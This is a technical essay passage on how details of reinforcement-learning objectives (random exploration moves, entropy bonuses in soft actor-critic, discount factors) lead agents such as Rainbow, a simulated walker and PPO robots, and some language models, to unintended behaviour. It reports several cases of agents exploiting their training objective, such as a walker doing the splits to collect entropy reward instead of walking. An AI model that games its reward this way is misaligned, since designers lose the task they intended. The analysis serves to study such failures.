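This method is slow because the agent has to wait for a random move. If one sideways move from the wall opens a box, a random move opens one with probability ε/2 per step, so the agent waits 2/ε steps on average. Suppose the prize is 50 and each step gives a reward of −1, as elsewhere in the suite. The agent wins half the time, so its average return is 25 − 2/ε, ignoring the limit of 100 steps per episode. At ε = 0.2, it is 15. An agent that walks straight to a box at the same ε averages less than 2, since it wins only when a random move takes it to the other box. The two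 methods have the same average return at ε = 0.08.

Leike and colleagues lowered ε steadily from 1 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps. On these figures, bumping into the wall was the better method for about the first 836,000 steps. At ε = 0.01, the average wait would be 200 steps, twice the length of an episode. The agent then has only a 39% chance of opening any box, and its average return drops to about −69. Walking to a box that is almost certainly empty would lose the agent about 1 point. The wall policy was the best available to an ε-greedy agent at first, but it ended up far worse than walking to a box, with or without the remaining random moves.

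It is odd that a Q-learning agent found this policy, since its targets leave out the random moves. It would not have done so if the boxes' contents were fixed, because bumping into the wall loses a point and leaves the same choice open, so the true Q-value of that move is always below that of the better box. The agent probably learned the policy because of the foe, which empties a box as soon as the agent prefers it and so lowers the agent's estimate for that box. The foe cannot use a preference for the wall to choose which box to empty. Leike and colleagues report the behaviour but no experiment that separates these steps.

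A2C, the other algorithm they tested, learns action probabilities directly and can settle on an even split without any forced moves. It solved the adversarial room almost optimally. Its objective included an entropy bonus, which the next section covers.

So the same kind of noise leads to opposite behaviour. The Sarsa agent takes a longer route to keep its random moves rare, because they stop it from reaching the gold. In the adversarial room, Rainbow goes where a random move will decide for it, because the noise is its only source of unpredictability. Someone who watched only Rainbow would see it pushing against a wall and could easily think it was broken, which is true only late in training.

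### Language models and the flask

Gallego gave the whisky task to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt described the flask as an "item" worth 5 points and did not mention that it makes later actions random. Each model wrote its whole sequence of moves at once. Its weights never changed, and only a short written list of rules carried over between calls.

He compared four conditions, each with three rounds of three episodes and three random seeds. In the main condition, the model saw after each round which steps had set off a one-bit danger warning and rewrote its rules. In another, it rewrote them using only the rewards. The other two used fixed prompts, one of which included an instruction to reason step by step.

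Both models avoided the flask by the final round whenever they could rewrite their rules, with a median return of 44. With a fixed prompt they drank every time and scored 1. The danger signal made no real difference, since the drop in reward was enough by itself. Results with the signal were the same even when half of the harmless steps also produced a warning. In one Claude run that Gallego reports round by round, the model drank in all three episodes of the first round and in none after that, when its rules included treating the flask's square as a wall.

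The score of 1 is much lower than the 22 estimated above because these models had already committed to a plan, whereas a Q-learning agent can check its position after each random move and head for the gold again. A four-move plan that collects the flask but never reaches the gold earns 5 points minus 4 for the moves, which gives 1. If three moves remain after the flask, all three go the right way only about 3% of the time. Gallego's hidden safety score also subtracts the flask's 5 points, giving −4, but Leike and colleagues counted those points as real.

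The failures with a fixed prompt therefore have a different cause from Rainbow's. Rainbow encountered the drunken moves repeatedly, but its update discarded them. The fixed-prompt models had no information about the randomness and could not carry anything from one episode to the next. The successful models adopted a rule against entering one square, whereas Sarsa estimates how much the random moves would reduce the reward. The rule is enough here but would be too strict if the flask were sometimes worth drinking.

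Gallego also wrote a version without a grid, in which an agent with a coding task can install a plugin that gives 5 points but corrupts each later action with 90% probability. The models that could revise their rules finished with a median score of 43, compared with −3 for those with a fixed prompt.

### Noise that continues after training

Agents often keep making random moves after training, as they did in the Atari tests by Shani and colleagues. In tests on the cliff grid with ε = 0.05, an agent that took the detour would score about 11 points more per episode than one whose values leave out the noise. Other sources of noise are outside the engineer's control. Langlois and Everitt mention damaged actuators in robots and errors introduced when engineers compress policies to fit limited hardware.

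Language models commonly produce text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and randomly sampling one from that distribution. A setting called the *temperature*, T, adjusts the distribution by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Unlike the random moves of an ε-greedy agent, these draws favour more probable tokens.

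Small chances of error still add up over a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 200 points at which the model gives the right token a probability of 99% and a token that would ruin the answer 1%. At T = 1, only 13% of answers avoid all the ruinous tokens. At T = 0.5, the chance of picking one falls to about 0.01% per point, and 98% of answers avoid them all.

If reinforcement learning scores answers that the model sampled at temperature 1, the training objective includes mistakes caused by random sampling, just as Sarsa's includes falls from the cliff during exploration. The model can get more reward by making risky choices less random or by leaving room to catch mistakes, for instance by checking a sum before giving the result. Running the same model later at a much lower temperature removes most of these mistakes, but the model still checks its work, and some of that checking may look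 like wasted effort.

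## The walking robot that does the splits for an entropy bonus

Random moves made the agents on the cliff and whisky grids lose reward. An entropy bonus rewards an agent for choosing randomly, so the agent can gain by staying wherever random choices do no harm. In *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, Yu, Zhang and Xu trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk across uneven ground. Walking the whole course earns 300 points, spread evenly over the distance, and a fall loses 100 points and ends the episode. After about a million training steps, most episodes began to last until the time limit of 1,600 steps. At two million steps, the researchers found that the robot sometimes did the splits and stayed there. It made no progress in that position, but it could move its joints at random without falling, and each step spent doing so had earned an entropy bonus earlier in training.

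The bonus can be large compared with the task reward. The robot has four motors, each controlled by a number between −1 and 1. Choosing that number uniformly at random gives an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, so at the starting weight of α = 1 the bonus for all four motors can reach 2.8 points per step, or about 4,400 points over 1,600 steps. The robot collected less because α fell during training.

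### How soft actor-critic pays for randomness

The researchers used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two kinds of neural network. The *critic* estimates how good each action is, and the *actor* is the policy. The critic's estimates are "soft" values, which means that they include future entropy bonuses:

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions + α·H(π in state s)

Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ·V(s′)

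The actor then changes its action probabilities in each state to increase the average Q-value plus α times the entropy. If the actor can represent any distribution, this gives the softmax policy from the first section.

To keep the policy near its target entropy, SAC usually lowers α when the policy is more random than the target and raises it when the policy is less random. Entropy can be negative for continuous actions, because a uniform choice over an interval of width w has entropy log w. The walker's target was −1.61 per motor, the entropy of a uniform choice over a tenth of the range. α and the policy's randomness therefore start high and usually fall during training.

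This procedure uses entropy in two ways, with different effects. In the actor's update, entropy makes the policy more random in whatever state the agent is in. In the critic's target, it is added to the reward, so it also makes some states more valuable than others. Yu and colleagues call the first use the *entropy cost* and the second the *entropy reward*. A2C, which solved the adversarial room in the previous section, has only the entropy cost. The splits come from the entropy reward, because the critic learned that a long episode on the ground brings many bonuses.

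The bonus had mostly gone by about 1.2 million steps, but the robot was still doing the splits at two million. By then, walking would have scored higher on both the training objective and the task reward. The robot had started doing the splits to earn the bonus, and it continued because it failed to adapt when the objective changed.

### A chain that is better left unfinished

The same researchers built a smaller problem in which the effect is easy to calculate. It has five nodes in a row, and the agent starts at the left end. Each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right end, which ends the episode. To move, the agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A number of 0.8 or more moves it right, and any other number moves it left.

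A uniformly random choice earns an entropy bonus of 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.14 per step at α = 0.2. After the cost of 0.05, the agent gains 0.09 for every step that it stays in the chain. It also stays for a very long time, because it moves right only one time in ten and needs about 9,200 steps on average to reach the end. An agent that goes straight there has to choose within a tenth of the range, which has negative entropy and so costs a further 0.32 per step. With γ = 0.99, the two policies compare as follows:

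| Policy | Task reward, 50-step limit | Discounted score with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the end | −0.2 | −1.5 |
| Uniformly random | −2.5 | 8.9 |

The last column is calculated as if the episode could go on forever, which is also how SAC estimates value here when an episode ends only because it reaches its time limit. Random wandering keeps giving a net gain at every step as long as α is above about 0.07.

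An entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy differ only by a constant, so they were treated as equivalent in the first section. That holds when the number of steps is fixed, but in the chain the entropy bonus adds the constant at every step, which rewards the agent for taking more steps. With the KL penalty, wandering randomly would score −5.0 and going straight to the end −2.0, so the agent would do better to finish.

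Yu and colleagues tried two repairs. *SACLite* removes entropy from the critic's target but keeps it in the actor's update. *SACZero* keeps entropy in the reward but subtracts a running average, so an ordinary step gets a bonus of about zero. With α fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly ever reached the end, while both repaired versions learned to do so. When α could adjust, SAC eventually succeeded every time but took longer. The researchers then changed the chain so that the episode continued at the right end, where steps carried no penalty. The agent could now collect bonuses there too, and all three methods learned the best policy.

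On the walker, SACZero and SACLite both quickly stopped doing the splits. SACLite also did best on a harder course with pits and stairs, ahead of SACZero. SACZero subtracts the average from the bonus, which stops it from favouring longer episodes in general, but states that allow more randomness than average still earn extra reward.

In a wider set of tests, SAC did much worse than SACLite on two of four robot-arm tasks, even though those tasks have no early ending for the agent to delay. The methods performed almost equally on four standard running tasks. Across the study, most of the exploration benefit came from including entropy in the actor's update, while adding it to the reward helped little or did harm. A policy with negative entropy can also cause the opposite of the walker's problem, because the entropy term then lowers the reward at every step and the agent gains by ending the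 episode early.

### When the better state needs precision

An agent can also earn entropy without prolonging the episode. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, constructed a problem in which every episode has the same length and the bonus still leads the agent to the wrong behaviour.

The agent again chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state, and any other number takes it to a bad one. In the good state, the agent chooses a second number, earning 1 point if it is between −0.1 and 0.1 and losing 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 point whatever it chooses. To maximise the task reward, the agent should go to the good state and choose a number in that range, which earns 1 point.

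With α = 1, the soft value of a final state is the logarithm of the integral of exp(reward) over all actions:

good state: log(0.2·e¹ + 1.8·e⁻²⁰) = −0.609

bad state: log(2·e⁻¹) = −0.307

After one step of discounting at γ = 0.99, these become −0.603 and −0.304 at the first choice, as in the paper's appendix. The bad state has the higher value because the agent can choose from a range ten times as wide there. The wider range adds log 10, or about 2.3 points, to the entropy bonus, which outweighs the 2-point difference in reward.

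The best policy for this objective therefore goes to the bad state 57% of the time and the good state 43%. Its average task reward is about −0.15, when it could be 1. The preference reverses once α falls below 0.87, and at α = 0.2 the agent would go to the good state more than 99.9% of the time. Lowering α doesn't remove the problem in general, because multiplying all the rewards by the new α restores the same choice.

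SAC cannot represent that 57:43 policy exactly because it draws actions from a Gaussian distribution and squashes them into the allowed range. In the good state, the Gaussian has to be much narrower than the window to keep its tails out of the region with the 20-point penalty, and this lowers its entropy further. In the bad state, the policy can be almost uniform. Zhang and colleagues use the policies their agent learned to calculate first-choice values of −1.696 for the good state and −0.485 for the bad one. The widths they list for those policies give about −1.2 and −0.3 instead, but the gap is three to four times as large as before on either calculation.

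The Gaussian also has a single peak, and SAC placed it in the middle of the wrong half. Engineers often test a trained agent by always using the centre of its action distribution, which would send this agent to the bad state every time. The paper reports that almost all trajectories ended in the bad state. The optimal Gaussian for these values would be wide enough to send roughly a third of trajectories to the good state, so the trained policy had probably become too narrow even for the objective it was trained on.

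### How far the bonus can mislead

Zhang and colleagues generalise the example into a theorem that covers any decision process with continuous actions. A designer picks a state and inserts a new one between it and each state that can follow it. At each new state, some actions lead on as before and the rest lead to a dead end. The designer can make the entropy-regularised optimum at the chosen state equal any distribution by choosing the widths of the two ranges of actions and the dead end's reward. The behaviour elsewhere stays the same, and suitable rewards at the new states also leave the best policy by the task reward unchanged.

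If the designer does this at every state, the policy that is best with the entropy bonus can earn as little as the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal for the objective, so more exploration or training would not help. It applies to an environment built for the purpose, with a known α, and does not establish how often ordinary tasks have this structure.

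In three simulated control problems, soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses an entropy bonus, did worse than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps and had no entropy bonus here. In the first problem, a fast vehicle has to steer and brake its way back onto a curved track. In the second, a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has to follow a straight path after a small disturbance. The third involves a four-legged robot with eight joints. SAC could fly the quadrotor in a simplified version where it controlled only thrust and pitch, but it always failed when it had to set all four rotor speeds. PPO learned both versions.

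SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. The researchers therefore trained a second critic on the same experience without the entropy bonuses. At a moment when the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC's soft values were highest for an action that took it further away. The second critic's values were highest in a small region of actions that steered and braked it back, which is also what PPO did.

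They then changed SAC so that the actor used the plain values wherever the two critics disagreed strongly. Comparing SAC with this version, SAC-AdaEnt, isolates the effect of the bonus better than comparing it with PPO. The table gives average scores and standard deviations, and includes Hopper, a one-legged robot for which the entropy bonus is known to work well.

| Task | SAC, α = 0.2 | SAC, adjusted α | SAC-AdaEnt |
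|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | −2,004 ± 868 | −1,552 ± 637 | −1,250 ± 725 |
| Quadrotor | −475 ± 245 | −667 ± 233 | −248 ± 45 |
| Hopper | 3,484 ± 324 | 2,572 ± 901 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The improvement is clear on the quadrotor, but on the vehicle it is about as large as the variation between runs. Adjusting α automatically improved performance on the vehicle and worsened it on the quadrotor, perhaps because one weight has to work in every state, including the few where the agent needs precision. Soft Q-learning, another method that adds entropy to the reward, also improved on both tasks with the same change.

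The entropy bonus raised the task reward in other environments. In one, a wall stands between the agent and its goal, and moving straight ahead brings a small immediate gain. The PPO agent got stuck in front of the wall as its policy grew less random, and it never found the way round. SAC's bonus kept its agent trying actions near the ends of the wall, and it reached the goal. On Hopper, SAC made the robot lean forward at a point in training when its plain value estimates were higher for safer poses, and this led to faster hopping later.

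### A limit on the lost return

With a finite number of actions |A|, the best policy under an entropy bonus can lose at most

α·log|A| / (1 − γ)

of discounted task reward. The proof is short. The policy that is best with the bonus scores at least as high on task reward plus bonus as the policy that is best by task reward alone. Any task reward that it gives up must therefore come back as extra entropy. The entropy lies between 0 and log|A| at each step, and the discounted sum of log|A| over all steps is log|A|/(1 − γ). Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give a proof along these lines and credit the general result to *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019).

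With four actions, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the upper bound on the loss is about 14 points. The actual loss is often far smaller. Müller and Cayci prove that it shrinks exponentially as α falls, roughly like exp(−Δ/α), where Δ depends on the problem. The bound shrinks only in proportion to α. For a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, the bound is 0.35 and the loss is 0.12 at α = 0.5. At α = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 and the loss is 0.00005.

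The bound is much closer to the actual loss when there are many bad actions. Suppose one action is worth 1 and a very large number are worth 0. If α·log|A| equals 1, the best policy takes the good action about half the time and loses 0.5, which is half the bound.

Continuous actions have no finite |A|, but if the number of steps is fixed, the same argument works with the KL divergence of the best task policy from a uniform one. In the narrow-window problem at α = 1, this limits the loss to about 3.0 points, and the actual loss is about 1.1. The limit grows without end as the window narrows, so it is consistent with the theorem on misleading environments, whose construction can require any degree of precision.

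### Robustness as a defence

An agent that can do its task while acting randomly should cope better when something goes wrong. Yu and colleagues report that Eysenbach and Levine showed this in 2021, in theory and in experiments, for changes to the environment and the reward. If this is right, giving up some task reward for safety may be reasonable.

In the argument for rewards, an opponent replaces r(s, a) with r(s, a) − α·log π(a|s). Averaged over the policy's actions, this equals the task reward plus the entropy bonus, so a policy that scores high on the training objective also scores high against that opponent. The guarantee covers the changes this opponent could make, which may differ from those an agent will meet in use.

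To test robustness to changes in the environment, the researchers trained SAC and SACLite to cross an open square and then put an L-shaped obstacle in the way. Over 500 episodes, SAC earned 9.46 on average and SACLite 9.68, compared with a best possible return of about 10.3 without the obstacle. SACLite also did well under the changed rewards. Rewarding entropy was unnecessary for robustness here. The comparison included no agent trained without any entropy, so it can't show how much the remaining use of entropy contributed.

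The problem with the narrow window is a stricter test because the cautious choice could be right there. If the agent's second action were uniformly random with probability p, going to the good state would earn 1 − 18.9p on average, and the bad state would be better whenever p was above about 11%. A designer who expected that much noise might want an agent that avoids the good state.

But the bonus doesn't measure this danger. If the penalty for missing the window were 5 points instead of 20, the good state would be worth entering unless more than 37% of second actions were random. If the penalty were 1,000 points, the good state would be worth entering only if fewer than 0.2% were random. The entropy-regularised policy chooses the bad state 57% of the time with all three penalties. Its choice depends on how narrow the window is, and hardly at all on the size of the penalty once that is large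 enough to make missing worth avoiding.

The other cases give the defence little support. The quadrotor began with a small disturbance, the kind a robust policy should handle, but SAC couldn't keep it on the path. The robot doing the splits is stable, but it never moves forward, so it fails at its task under almost any conditions.

### Language models and the long tail of bad tokens

Reinforcement learning tends to make language models less random. In the training runs in *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average probability of the most likely token rose to about 99% on mathematics and number puzzles. A model with so little randomness rarely produces anything new, so learning slows down. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with a positive advantage, meaning those from answers that did better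 than expected. Training makes these tokens more likely, even though many were already likely.

With a typical vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, the obvious remedy, an entropy bonus, suffers far more from the first section's problem of many worthless actions. If one token is worth 1 point and the rest are worth 0, the softmax policy at α = 0.1 picks the good one only 13% of the time, compared with 99.99% with only three other tokens.

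Real models start with nearly all of these tokens at very low probability, and engineers use much smaller weights, often around 0.001. But as with the sampling errors in the previous section, even a small chance of error at each step matters in a long answer. If each step has a 0.1% chance of producing a ruinous token, 60% of answers avoid one for 512 tokens, but fewer than 2% do for 4,096.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters by varying the maximum length of its answers. On competition mathematics problems, an entropy-bonus weight of 0.001 or 0.0001 improved accuracy when answers could have up to 512 tokens. At limits of 4,096 tokens or more, every weight they tried reduced accuracy. On *Countdown*, where the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points with a 32-token limit and by 64 points,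 from 64% to almost zero, with a 512-token limit.

During tests, the model sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability, so a small shift of probability to rare tokens could not directly harm the test answers. With the milder weights, the harm probably arose in training, where the model sampled from the whole vocabulary and learned from the resulting answers.

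With a weight of 0.001, the bonus did slightly worse than no bonus in four of six comparisons across two model sizes and three tasks. The differences in accuracy were all below one percentage point, too small to be strong evidence on their own. The researchers' alternative rewards entropy only among the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. It beat training without a bonus in all six comparisons, and raised *Countdown* accuracy on the smaller model from 64.1% to 67.0%. The larger model had only 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much bigger ones. A penalty for moving away from a reference model also protects against rare tokens, since the reference model gives them little probability.

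Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound that makes the role of scarce good answers explicit. If an answer has T tokens and N of the possible answers are optimal, the part of the bound caused by the bonus is

α·log( |A|ᵀ / N )

This is α times the logarithm of the ratio of possible answers to good ones. In an artificial problem with 100,000 actions, a bonus helped when 10 or 15 of them were optimal and gave no benefit when five or fewer were. For real models, the formula gives no useful guarantee. With α = 0.002 and answers of 3,072 tokens, it comes to about 73 points unless the number of good answers is astronomically large, while a correct answer typically earns 1 point.

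In Shen's experiments on mathematics models, the entropy bonus did better than the bound suggests. Adding a plain bonus to GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question, raised the score in eight of twelve comparisons, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. The average gain was 0.3 percentage points in one training setting and 0.9 in the other. A version that ignored the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and adjusted α during training gained 1.8 and 2.7 points. Shen says the smaller vocabulary reduces the bias, but by his formula, removing a third of the tokens lowers log|A| by only about 3%. The gain may depend more on which tokens he removed than on how many.

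Researchers have not settled whether language models need the entropy bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports strong results both with and without it. The survey suggests applying the bonus to individual tokens, because a model is uncertain at only a few points in its reasoning and extra randomness elsewhere is wasted.

Shen also found that models trained with an entropy term wrote somewhat longer answers. When he kept α constant, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and the answers grew longer with repeated reasoning that didn't improve the scores. The walker had stayed on the ground because each extra step brought a bonus, but in these language models entropy entered only the policy update, so a longer answer brought no such bonus. Shen suggests that a less certain model tends to keep writing. Adjusting α during training kept the answers shorter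 at about the same accuracy.

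## The discounted robot that lets deadlines pass

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, ten points that are 230 steps away count for 10 × 0.99²³⁰, or 0.99 points, so the best policy takes a single point now instead. The agent then earns nine points less task reward than it would have by waiting.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the *effective horizon*. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but half of the total weight falls on the first 69 steps. Discounting also has the same effect on the best policy as a fixed chance of 1−γ that the episode ends after each step, so an agent trained at 0.99 acts as if each step had a 1% chance of being the last.

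Suppose an agent can have a small reward a now or a larger reward b after k steps. Waiting gives the higher discounted return if γᵏ·b is greater than a, or equivalently if γ is above the *switching point* (a/b)^(1/k).

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Longest wait at which ten points beat one point now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | practically 0 | 21 steps |
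| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.00004 | 229 steps |
| 0.9975 | 400 steps | 0.08 | 919 steps |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.37 | 2,301 steps |

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, looked for a switching point by experiment. Their agent knew exactly how its environment worked, so faulty learning could not affect the result. At each step it could take 4 points or work towards a 1,000-point reward that took six steps to reach. At γ = 0.4 and below, it took the 4 points every time and collected 792 points in 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always waited and collected 33,000. The switching point is about 0.44 if the large reward comes six steps later than the first small one, counting the small rewards the agent gives up while it waits. At 0.5 the agent wavered between the two policies, probably because its search for the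 best plan was approximate.

Discounting by a constant factor doesn't make an agent put things off and then change its plan. The relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the time between them, so it stays the same as both come closer. In the tests with this kind of discounting, the agent always followed the plan it had made one step earlier.

### Fifteen zones and fifteen timers

These effects are easy to calculate in small problems, but in a complex task usually nobody knows the best undiscounted return. Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, built tasks in which they could compare agents on both measures. In the main one, TimedTSP, a simulated robot accelerates and steers around an area with 15 zones. Each zone has a timer the robot can observe, and the episode ends if any timer runs out before the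 robot has visited that zone. The robot gets 1 point for each new zone and, if it visits all 15, another 0.01 points for every step left of the 2,000 allowed. The positions and timers change in every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

A hypothetical map illustrates the effect of discounting. The robot can visit three nearby zones after 50, 100 and 150 steps, but a timer on the far side then runs out. The robot could instead visit two urgent zones first, after 150 and 250 steps, and then the other 13 at intervals of 50 steps.

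| Route | Undiscounted return | Discounted return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Three nearby zones, then a timer runs out | 3 | 1.19 |
| Urgent zones first, then all the others | 26 | 0.43 |

The first route yields less than an eighth of the second route's task reward but almost three times its discounted return. The second route includes an 11-point bonus for finishing early, but the bonus comes after 900 steps and adds only about 0.001 to the discounted return. The two routes have equal discounted returns when γ is about 0.995, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 200 steps.

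Li and colleagues found this behaviour in agents trained with PPO, the algorithm used for the quadrotor in the previous section. On one difficult map, two zones started close to timing out. The agents trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most of their runs soon ended when a timer expired. The agents trained without discounting went straight to the two urgent zones in every run.

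The table gives average scores on TimedTSP over 500 episodes, from five trained policies on 100 maps each. The researchers scored the same behaviour with and without a discount.

| Agent | Score at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained at γ = 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| Modified PPO trained at γ = 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Zone-goals, which picks zones at γ = 1 | 0.91 | 21.95 |

The discounted agent scored highest on the measure it was trained on and lowest on the task reward. If it had simply learned less well than the other agents, it would have scored lower than them on both.

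The three agents also differ in other ways. Plain PPO learned badly without discounting, so the researchers modified it. The modified critic predicts how much the return varies as well as its average, and training adjusts the critic's estimates more cautiously where the return varies a lot. The modification alone doesn't explain the higher undiscounted score, because it brought no benefit at a discount factor of 0.99.

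Zone-goals has a bigger advantage. It uses one policy to choose the next zone and another to steer there, a division the researchers designed by hand for these tasks. Only the zone-choosing policy trained without discounting, while the steering policy used γ = 0.99. Much of Zone-goals' lead over the other agents may therefore come from the simpler choice it faces. The gap of about two points between the two PPO agents is better evidence of how much discounting hurts performance, although the undiscounted agent may also have lost points because its objective is harder to learn.

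Without the timers, a short horizon does less harm. In PointTSP, the robot has to visit all 15 zones as quickly as possible. The discounted agent reached the first few zones sooner than Zone-goals but often left outlying ones until the end, and it took longer overall. Its undiscounted return was 23.48, compared with 24.24 for Zone-goals. If both always finished, the difference amounts to 76 steps. The modified PPO agent's return was 23.36, so removing the discount alone did not improve the return on this task.

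### A task where the discounted agent loses on both measures

A third task, ColourMatch, shows that discounting can't explain every poor result. The robot has to make six zones the same colour as quickly as possible. Each visit to a zone changes its colour to the next in a fixed cycle of three. The reward depends on how much closer each change brings the robot to a solution, with the same kind of bonus for finishing early.

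| Agent | Score at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained at γ = 0.99 | 0.60 | 16.45 |
| Modified PPO trained at γ = 1 | 0.32 | 16.33 |
| Zone-goals | 0.93 | 18.95 |

Zone-goals beat the discounted agent even at γ = 0.99, so training had failed to find a policy that was better by the discounted agent's own objective. Li and colleagues suggest that the task requires harder reasoning, since it isn't obvious even whether the next visit will bring a positive reward.

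This result also limits what we can conclude from the TimedTSP scores. The reversal in the rankings shows that the two objectives favour different behaviour, but not that the discounted agent found the best policy for its own objective. It had the best discounted score of the three agents, but another agent, such as a version of Zone-goals that chose its zones at γ = 0.99, might have beaten it.

### Why designers discount anyway

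Plain PPO scored higher on all three tasks when trained with a lower γ, even though the scores were undiscounted. The agent trained without a discount scored lower because it learned so badly.

One reason is that discounting lowers the variance of the return. If the reward at every step varied independently by the same amount, the variance of a 2,000-step return would be 2,000 times that of a single reward without discounting, but only about 50 times at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues ran the same policy 20 times from the same starting position and found that the variance of the undiscounted return rose steeply with episode length, while at 0.99 it stayed fairly low. Without discounting, the critic needs far more data to learn the average return, and a few unusual episodes can distort its estimates.

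A second difficulty arises when an agent receives rewards all the time. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, splits the discounted value of a state into parts:

V_γ(s) = ρ/(1−γ) + V(s) + e_γ(s)

ρ is the average reward per step, V(s) is the extra reward from starting in state s, and e_γ(s) is an error term that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In most of the problems he considers, ρ is the same for every state, so the first term doesn't help the agent choose, but it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In one of his examples at γ = 0.99, the better action is worth 100.502 and the worse one 100.482, so an error of 0.02% in the estimates is enough to reverse the choice. His solution is to learn the average reward separately and subtract it.

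The third reason is limited data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied agents that estimate how the environment works from a limited sample and then plan as if the estimate were correct. They found that such an agent can earn more by planning with a lower γ than the one used to judge it. A long horizon lets the agent fit its plan to chance patterns in the data, much as a very flexible curve can fit noise in a set of points.

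They made this precise by fixing the states, actions and rewards, then counting every policy that would be best under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, which takes the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). The set of possible best policies can only grow as γ rises, because slowing the environment down can offset the change in γ. For example, a policy that is best at γ = 0.9 is also best at γ = 0.99 if the environment is slowed so that the agent stays where it is with a probability of 91% at each step. With ten states and two actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close enough to 1.

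This gives a bound on the loss from planning with γ when γₑ is the discount factor used to judge the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

R·(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)·√( log(2·|S|·|A|·|Π|/δ) / (2n) )

where R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term is the cost of looking less far ahead, and it shrinks as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the cost of planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The bound explains the direction of the effect but is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while the highest possible value is 100R.

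Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. The agent learned from between 5 and 50 sequences of ten steps each, and they judged its plans at γ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65. They found the same pattern when they limited how many steps ahead a search program looked. Medium depths worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulated runs.

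Low values of γ probably do little harm in these random environments. Every action brings some reward and leads to one of five states, so a bad choice rarely has lasting effects. But in the task with the timers, one wrong choice at the start can end the episode. The finding that a shorter horizon helps when data are scarce is sound, but it doesn't imply that the same horizon would be harmless for the robot.

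Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, identified what a lower γ does to the learning rule. The standard update for a state's value with step size η is

V(s) ← V(s) + η·[ r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket can be rewritten in terms of the higher factor γₑ:

(γ/γₑ)·[ (γₑ/γ)·r + γₑ·V(s′) − V(s) − (γₑ/γ − 1)·V(s) ]

This is the update for γₑ with slightly larger rewards, a slightly smaller step and an extra term that pulls the estimate towards zero. A penalty on the square of V(s) with weight (γₑ − γ)/(2γ) produces the same pull. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is therefore equivalent to adding a penalty with weight 0.05 and multiplying the rewards by 1.1. Such penalties are a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise.

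In experiments on small random grids, a lower γ made the value estimates more accurate when data were limited, and an ordinary penalty on squared values worked about as well. Both helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment.

The equivalence also means that you can't tell how far ahead an agent looks from γ alone. If the agent stores a separate value for each state and its data cover the states evenly, a penalty on squared values at γ = 0.99 ranks the states as a lower discount factor would. An engineer who replaced the discount with such a penalty could get the same short-sighted behaviour.

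### How close to 1 is close enough

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, there is always a policy that is best for every γ below 1 from some threshold γ₀ upwards. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*. It maximises the average reward per step, with ties broken in favour of policies that collect more reward early on.

Schneckenreither gives an example with a robot that can repeat one of two errands. The printer errand takes 5 steps and earns 5 points at the end. The mail errand takes 10 steps and earns 20. (His text gives the mail reward as 10, but the average of 2 points per step and the threshold he states both require 20.) Starting from the point where the robot chooses, the mail errand has the higher discounted return if

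20γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰) > 5γ⁴/(1 − γ⁵)

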